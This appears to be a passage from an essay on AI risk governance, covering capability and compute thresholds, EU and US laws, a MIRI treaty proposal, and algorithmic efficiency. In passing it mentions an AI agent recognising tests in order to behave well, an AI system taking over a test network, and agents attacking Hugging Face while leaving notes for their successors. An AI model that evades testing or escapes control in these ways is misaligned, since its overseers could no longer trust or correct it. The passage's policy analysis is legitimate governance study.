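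If developers apply it too strictly, though, every capable model fails, and people can't tell which one deserves the most attention. Even 3,000 attempts without a success leave a success rate of one in 1,000 plausible, and if nobody can recognise a success, no number of failures can rule one out. Anthropic found that its uncertainty about thresholds weakened its case when it tried to persuade others to act.

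Caution also costs money and time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", though he said the six-week postponement was proactive and not a response to a particular risk.

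If a delay costs $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Such figures would justify delay even for very small risks, but only if the delay prevents the catastrophe rather than postponing it. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a real difficulty, though the argument also serves the interests of any company that would rather not stop.

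The first version of Anthropic's policy was firmer. It committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company.

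A workable standard probably lies between the two. Developers could assume a model has a capability once it passes all the easier tests that previously ruled it out, and then choose safeguards according to how bad the harm would be. Both companies have moved towards this approach for cases where they can't tell whether a model has the capability.

### Does any framework cover nanotechnology?

Neither company lists nanotechnology design as a separate capability, and OpenAI's framework makes it difficult to add. The Decoder reports that OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A model that could design self-copying machines might meet every condition except measurability, because nobody could score its designs. The natural place for it would be the framework's separate research categories, which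 cover less well understood risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so the criteria may change.

Anthropic's policy comes closer, because its threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Molecular machines would fit easily among these fields, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. The policy's threshold for novel weapons might also catch part of Yudkowsky's route to nanotechnology, which begins with designed proteins, but only if someone recognised the proteins as a weapon.

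Both companies therefore concentrate on what they can measure. That is understandable, since a threshold is useful only if someone can apply it, but this approach leaves out the kind of work for which people would most need a warning.

Anthropic argues that faster AI research alone could bring on all the other threats very quickly, so a threshold for AI research gives some warning about abilities that nobody can test. The threshold should work best for general models, which tend to improve at many things together. It would work badly for a specialised system like AlphaFold, which could become far better at designing molecules without speeding up AI research.

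## Can the danger level be written as an amount of computation?

A developer may be unable to tell whether a model can design a molecular machine, but it knows roughly how much arithmetic it spent on training the model. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a network with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers choose both numbers before training starts, so they know months ahead whether they will exceed a legal compute threshold, which they could not learn from any capability test.

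California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year. The agency must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on all three criteria.

### The figures in force

| Law | Training compute | What a developer above it must do |
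|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ FLOP | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | over 10²⁶ | publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ | publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

At 40% of their top speed, ten thousand H100s, a common chip for training AI, would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations and about ten months to perform 10²⁶.

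Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The developer can contest the classification by showing what the model can and can't do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same classification, and it must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold.

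SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The computation it counts includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The final text of New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

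None of these figures is a danger level. The laws use them to determine who has to test and report, but let developers train models as large as they like. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

### Limits meant to prevent superintelligence

People who want to stop dangerous systems from existing propose much lower figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 begins to require reports. The treaty would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, and inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

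The draft would also require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, or 15,840 trillion operations a second, and open it to monitoring. Each chip costs roughly $30,000, so few people would exceed this threshold unintentionally. A secret run on an unregistered cluster would be slow, because 16 H100s running at 40% of top speed would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

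Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would make it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They argue that because nobody knows how to calculate the danger level, the safest choice is a low number. That is sensible if the alternative is extinction, but the figure of eight then comes from caution and convenience. A critic who thinks the risk is smaller has no calculation to dispute.

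*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms that choose between plans by how well each is expected to serve a goal over a long period. Regulators would estimate the computing power and other resources needed to give such an agent dangerous abilities, then set a limit on those resources safely below the estimate. The paper relies on resources rather than tests because an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave well, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape control would itself be dangerous.

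This is a better target than compute alone. A program like AlphaFold could grow without limit because it doesn't plan, while a planner would reach the limit early. But the boundary has become harder to draw since 2024. The proposal exempts systems that only imitate people, and most of a chatbot's training was imitation at the time. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, so regulators would have to decide whether a goal pursued for two days counts as long-term. They would also need to make the estimate of resources that Cohen and colleagues left to them.

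### How fast a fixed limit ages

A fixed limit gets weaker as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less training. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year, then:

years until a tenth of the compute is enough = 1 / log₁₀ r

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
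| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | Scher (2025) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied how well models predict text, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, put many tests on one scale and compared models by their scores. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how little compute later models need to match an earlier model's score. Some of that saving may come from training small models on the outputs of large ones, or from tuning models to the tests. A treaty that prevented the large models from being built would reduce the saving from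 training on their outputs.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 had just reached the danger level. At the slowest of these rates, a developer could train an equally capable model within the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2029, and at the fastest in 2026. The treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to make publishing such research illegal. The limit would need to fall every year without those bans, but enforcing them requires governments to police research as well as chips, which is much harder.

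Some evidence suggests that low limits go out of date more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main inventions of 2012 to 2023 on small models and surveyed the rest. It could account for less than a hundredfold saving in computation at that scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the transformer. If small models gained only a hundredfold in those 11 years, a tenfold saving took about five and a half years. That would favour a limit of 10²⁴ operations over one of 10²⁶, though a new method could work best at small scale.

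Yudkowsky expected the worst surprises to come from new methods. In the later of two 2021 conversations with him, Ngo cited an OpenAI study in which the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than any rate in the table. Yudkowsky replied that making a fixed algorithm more efficient often matters far less than switching to a different one. His example was deep learning, which started around 2006 after a long period when large neural networks didn't work, however much hardware people gave them. He said that after another change of that size, governments would have to lock down individual chips.

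### The dial

The laws also leave out computation used after training, though people can make some systems more capable by running them for longer. This was not an option with GPT-3 when Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it in 2021. The model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or some 350 billion, whether the question is easy or hard.

Ngo later objected that it was "pretty difficult to throw more compute at neural networks at runtime". Yudkowsky answered that designs that have trouble using more compute are likely to be replaced by better ones for that reason, plausibly before general intelligence becomes practical. The first half of his answer came true within three years, when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Each extra token of reasoning takes more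 inference compute, so changing the length of the chain changes how much compute the model uses at runtime.

OpenAI measured the effect in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), using a mathematics contest for strong American school pupils. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% when it gave one answer to each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000. OpenAI also plotted single-answer accuracy against inference compute, and accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute doubled. The compute axis had no units, so nobody outside the company could use the curve to set a compute limit.

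A developer can therefore make up for less training with more thinking. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in programs that play Hex. A program trained with a tenth of the compute played equally well if it had about 15 times as much for each move. If general models followed the same rule, a developer could train with 10²⁵ FLOP, stay well below the threshold in SB 53, and match a 10²⁶ model by using about 15 times as much compute on each problem. That would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but for a single important task, such as designing a weapon, it would cost very little compared with training. Hex is a small, exact game, and nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for engineering, but o1 makes it clear enough that more thinking can make up for less training.

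Legislators could also try to limit inference compute. The main advantage of limiting training compute is that developers can know the amount in advance, whereas they don't know how long each customer will run a model. A cap of a few hours per run would probably have stopped GPT-6 Astra from taking over AISI's test network, but users can divide a job into many short runs. Yudkowsky described a related tactic to Ngo, in which developers limit how much a system can attend to at once and raise the limit slowly, only as far as the task needs. He didn't think such tactics would make the problem safe, and he pointed out that the limit fails if anything the system reads depends on its own past. This could happen if agents leave notes for their successors, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

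A limit on chips avoids some of these difficulties, because training and running a model both require chips. But it restricts training much more than running. Eight H100s would need about three years to train GPT-3, but they have enough memory to run it and could serve many users at once. Someone who obtained a trained model's files could run it on hardware far too weak to train it.

### The least hardware that would do

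A chip limit that reliably prevented dangerous AI would have to be set below the computing power of the smallest machine that could run it. Nuclear engineers have solved a similar problem. Enough uranium-235 in one place can start a chain reaction, and how much is enough depends on its form and shape. An American safety standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1, gives limits of about 20 kilograms for the metal and 760 grams for uranium dissolved in water. Workers who stay below the relevant limit are safe whatever the shape of the container, because physicists have calculated the worst case.

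For a computer, the counterpart of the worst shape is the best possible algorithm, which nobody knows. Very small machines are easy to rule out. A Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, has 64 kilobytes of memory, too little to hold a plain list of the 20,000 words an adult might use. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith (2020) compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, which might be very hard to write. One H100 performs about that many. The Commodore managed perhaps 25,000, so a machine that is probably powerful enough is 40 billion times faster than one that is surely safe.

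Yudkowsky doubts that brains are a useful guide. He told Ngo that people and AI systems turn energy into thought through so many different steps that the amounts they use are practically unrelated, and that the same goes for computation. His guess was much lower than Carlsmith's figure. He said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got general AI to run on a home computer from 1995, which is roughly ten million times slower than an H100. He thought a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence on a 286, a processor from 1982. But he didn't know whether people would need a hundred years or a thousand to get near the 1995 machine. His guess is about the best algorithm people will ever find, whereas a treaty written now has to hold against the algorithms they find in the next ten or twenty years.

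*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a forum post, reports that Yudkowsky, Byrnes and its writer have each estimated that a current high-end personal computer, or something weaker, could probably run a general AI. If they are right, even the limit of eight chips is far too high to exclude every machine that could run one. The limit could still work by making the algorithm hard to find, since researchers who can't run large experiments learn more slowly.

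Ngo was more hopeful about the nuclear comparison. He pointed out that people could make much better plans for arms control once they knew how enrichment works, and he thought tracking compute had become a promising option for the same reason. Yudkowsky agreed that a narrow supply chain for chips might help. He said he would be a lot more cheerful about a few great powers controlling general AI if more powerful systems produced no more wealth, better software couldn't reduce the hardware they needed, and the point at which they destroyed the world was clearly labelled. For an AI that met the first and third conditions, he accepted that governments in control of all the training chips could keep it locked up for seven years while software improved 44-fold. Chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make, so limiting them can delay the danger. But 760 grams of uranium will be as safe in 2050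 as it is today, while eight chips may become dangerous as software improves.

### Could a limit make things worse?

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* also argues that lowering a limit on hardware can increase the danger. Let A be the least hardware that can run any general AI, and B the least that can run one that reliably avoids harming others. B can't be smaller than A, and is probably larger, because a designer could shrink the harmless system by removing whatever it uses to check whether others need the matter it plans to take. If governments set the limit between A and B, people can build a general AI, but not one that reliably avoids harming others.

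The argument is valid, but a low limit also makes it less likely that anyone builds a general AI. Suppose one in ten of the systems people would build with hardware above B is harmless, a figure the post's writer uses in the comments. If the chance that someone builds a general AI under a high limit is 50%, the chance of a harmful one is 45%. Every system built under a limit between A and B would be harmful, so that limit is worse only if the chance that someone builds one stays above 45%. A limit that removes most of the world's large computers would probably reduce that chance to well below 45%.

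One commenter thought the chance of getting a harmless system by luck was infinitesimal, in which case the gap hardly matters. Another suggested that B is infinite at present, because nobody knows how to build a harmless general AI on any hardware. The writer replied that B meant the minimum under any possible technology, and agreed that things would be quite different once people knew how to build one. The worry is therefore about how long to keep a limit, since a treaty that saved lives while nobody could build a safe system might later prevent people from building one.

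### A first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Falcon 180B, released in 2023, did worse on standard tests than Llama 3 8B, released the next year with less than a twentieth of the parameters. By the formula at the start of this section, the smaller model also used about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker adds that better data, longer reasoning and access to tools all raise capability without being counted in training compute. She recommends thresholds that adjust to the models released each year, a risk score with several components, and a clear statement of which risks a threshold should catch.

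Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) accept most of these facts in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what a developer must do. They defend it as a first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Regulators can therefore use it to pick out the few models that deserve testing, and the test results then determine what happens next.

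Their defence fits the laws in force. If the EU's threshold is ten times too low, some companies test models that turn out to be harmless. The same error in a ban would deprive society of all the useful systems between the limit that was set and the correct one, and a limit set too high could be fatal. Hooker's evidence therefore weakens the case for a treaty limit much more than the case for a reporting rule. MIRI would answer that the limit is deliberately far too low, which protects against her examples for a few years but also bans many harmless models.

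Even as a filter, though, training compute works badly for specialised systems. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 with about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold and below even the level at which MIRI's treaty would start monitoring. A program that designed molecular machines might be just as small. SB 53 and the RAISE Act wouldn't cover it at any size, because they apply only to models with broad training data and general uses. A 2023 order by President Biden tried to allow for specialised systems by requiring developers to report at 10²⁶ FLOP in general, but at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the three laws has a similar lower threshold.
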